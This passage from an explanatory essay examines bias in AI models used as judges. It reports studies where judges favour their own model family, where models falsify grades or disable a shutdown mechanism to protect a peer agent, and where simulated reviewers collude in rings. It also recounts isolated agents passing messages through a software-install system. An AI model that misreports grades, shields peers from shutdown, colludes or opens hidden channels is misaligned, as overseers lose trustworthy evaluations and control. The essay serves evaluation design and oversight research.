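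Smaller shifts take far more anchors to detect. With separate sets, each set would need about 1,000 answers to detect the average shift on borderline HarmBench answers, and more than 20,000 to detect the average shift on WildGuard.

### Preferring one's own family

Judges may also favour particular authors when nobody mentions any consequences. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this with four families of open models. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers from different families, in both orders. The answers from the judge's own family came from another model, so no judge saw its own. The table shows the average share of the vote that each family's answers received.

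| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Difference (points) | Own judge's preference over other families (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The last column is a misleading measure of favouritism because it also depends on how good each family's answers were. Qwen's answers did well with every judge, which makes the Qwen judge seem heavily biased. The Yi judge seems fair because Yi's answers were weak, which hides the extra support it gave them. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removes this problem and shows that the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families' answers equally.

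Part of the preference may be for familiar writing. Judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and they tended to prefer predictable text. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This is only an association, but it means a judge could show the same preference without favoring text because it came from its own family.

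More recent models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. Although the answers carried no names, all eight models favoured their own, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

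The study compares AI judges only with one another, but they can't all be right about their own answers. The correct positions of the eight answers must average 4.5, while a gap of 1.22 means that the judges ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average. They therefore ranked their own answers too high on average, whichever answers were really best.

Other studies have found little or no favouritism. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, checked for favouritism by the judge in a test of how models behave under pressure, such as whether they stay honest. Three judges scored about 450 transcripts from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored them higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, Petrova and Burden estimated the favouritism at 0.01 points.

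That estimate is less certain than it looks. If Claude models produced an eighth of the transcripts, in line with their share of the models tested, the margin of error would be roughly a quarter of a point. The published comparison also covers only Claude's ratings of Claude models, so it doesn't show whether the other two judges favoured models from their own families.

*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of judges scoring models from their own family more leniently, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. These studies differ in their models, tasks and scoring methods, so it isn't clear why some found favouritism and others didn't. A developer has to measure favouritism for the specific judge and task.

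### Grading a colleague that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models in scenarios where they had a relationship with another AI agent and doing their job properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. In some scenarios, the job was to grade the agent. An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, describes two grading tasks.

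In the first, the model summarised the other agent's financial results for the year and graded them from A to C. The agent had consistently lost money, so it should have received a C under the company's guidelines, which meant shutdown. In the second, the model scored 20 of the agent's outputs, which the researchers had designed to fail, against a benchmark. The agent would go out of service if it scored below a threshold.

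The model learned from a file or a stored memory how well it and the agent had worked together, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, but nobody asked it to protect the agent.

Potter and colleagues found that all eight models protected other agents in some way, and did so more when the agent had a good record. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift the agent above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown. An open refusal leaves the developer without a grade, but a false grade is worse because the developer may believe it.

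The study's most striking figures are for behaviors other than grading. The 99.7% that Kahn reports for Gemini 3 Flash, for example, is how often it disabled a shutdown mechanism. For grading, the study reports differences instead of simple frequencies. It adjusts the rate of false grades for a baseline and measures how much more often a model misbehaves when it believes nobody is monitoring it.

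The replication repeated parts of the study with five of the models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. Most of the trends went in the same direction as in the original. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged and obtained different results, perhaps because Google had changed the model without announcing it. Fifty runs are also too few to estimate rates precisely. If a model misreports the grade in 25 of 50 runs, the true rate could be from about 36% to 64%.

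The most informative control kept everything the same except that it replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the replication found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI agent. The favouritism therefore doesn't seem to be loyalty to other AI systems. It could be a preference for any colleague with a good record, combined with a reluctance to cause serious harm.

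Critics doubt that the scenarios are realistic. According to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, citing Axios, some suspect that the models recognised a simulation and that the set-up shaped the result. Potter replied, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." Kahn also cites Google DeepMind research in which the self-protective behaviour found in earlier studies nearly disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, told Kahn that the study's prompts contained no such language.

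Even so, few real grading tasks come with a trust score for the model under review and a rule that shuts it down. The study shows what judges may do when they have this information, and a developer can avoid much of the risk by withholding it. A judge that can read company files might still find it, as the models did in some of these scenarios.

### Reviewers in a ring

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, studied reviewers who gain from dishonest scores. They simulated scientific conferences where everyone both submits papers and reviews competitors' papers. In 90 of the simulations, language models played the 50 researchers over ten rounds. Conferences with rings had two, each made up of five allies.

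Reviewers could always score a paper honestly. Depending on the conference, they could also mark rivals down by two levels or give allies full marks. Each dishonest score carried a 1% chance of an audit and a two-round suspension. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they could, under a rule that let everyone submit the same number of papers.

| Reviewers | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
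|---|---|---|
| Outside the rings | 12% | 13% |
| Ring members aiming for the whole ring's success | 75% | 30% |
| Ring members aiming only for their own success | 39% | 26% |

Some of this sabotage makes sense for a ring. When a rival's paper fails, its place may go to any of several rejected papers. A ring of five has five times as many papers that could take the place as a member acting alone, but the risk of an audit is the same. In the last row, Li and colleagues removed this incentive by telling members to count only their own papers. The gap between members and other reviewers shrank, but 44% of it remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A simple program that maximised its own acceptances showed no such gap. Telling the models that they belonged to a group was apparently enough to make them treat outsiders worse.

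Ring members also gave allies' papers the top score in about 95% of cases, even when they were supposed to count only their own papers.

This doesn't show that AI judges will form rings on their own, because the prompt assigned the models to their rings and listed the dishonest options. It also supplied the honest score, so the experiment measured whether the models would misreport a score, not whether they could judge a paper. In further runs, DeepSeek agents could choose their own allies. They accepted about 20% of alliance proposals and ended up with about two allies each, but Li and colleagues had again offered them the option of forming alliances.

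Random assignment protects a large conference, as it does a large class, only if reviewers can't choose whose papers they get. In a simulation with 10,000 researchers, a 20-member ring got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the organisers granted 30% of the members' requests to review one another's papers, the figure rose to 71%.

### Telling leniency, favouritism and coordination apart

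A developer can separate leniency from favouritism by varying both the consequences and which model wrote the answer. Suppose a judge reviews faulty answers from model B and other models, first without a note and then with a note threatening shutdown. The table gives invented figures for the share of faults the judge misses.

| Author of the faulty answers | No consequences mentioned | Low scores lead to shutdown |
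|---|---|---|
| Other models | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 25% | 45% |

With the note, the share of faults the judge misses rises by 10 points in other models' work, which is leniency. It rises by 20 points in B's work, so the extra 10 points are favouritism that appears only when B has something to lose. The original 5-point gap is harder to interpret, because B's faults may be less obvious. That difference can't explain the extra 10 points, since the judge sees the same answers with and without the note.

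This comparison combines four uncertain rates, so it needs many answers with known faults. If each cell uses different answers, it needs about 630 per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra 10 points. Showing the judge the same answers with and without the note would usually reduce that number. Experts would still have to confirm the faults, and B's answers should be ones B actually wrote, because the judge may react to their style.

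Judges can be lenient or show favouritism without any contact with each other. Suppose two judges independently miss 20% of faults each, so that both miss the same 4%. If a note about shutdown raises each judge's miss rate to 35%, both will miss the same 12% or so, and the panel will miss about three times as many faults as before.

To show that two judges are coordinating, the developer has to change something about the other judge. If A passes B's faulty work only while B is also grading A's, and stops when a different model takes over grading A, A is probably passing the work in exchange for lenient grades. If both judges become stricter when the developer blocks their messages, the messages were probably helping them coordinate. None of the three experiments ran such a test on judges that had arranged their grades without being offered the chance to do so.

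The developer also has to check that blocked judges can't communicate. METR found that in the July 2026 evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a system meant for installing software. Those agents were taking a test, not grading one, but judges that share a similar system might find the same kind of channel. A comparison between judges with and without a channel is therefore reliable only if the developer searches the logs of everything that both groups could write to.
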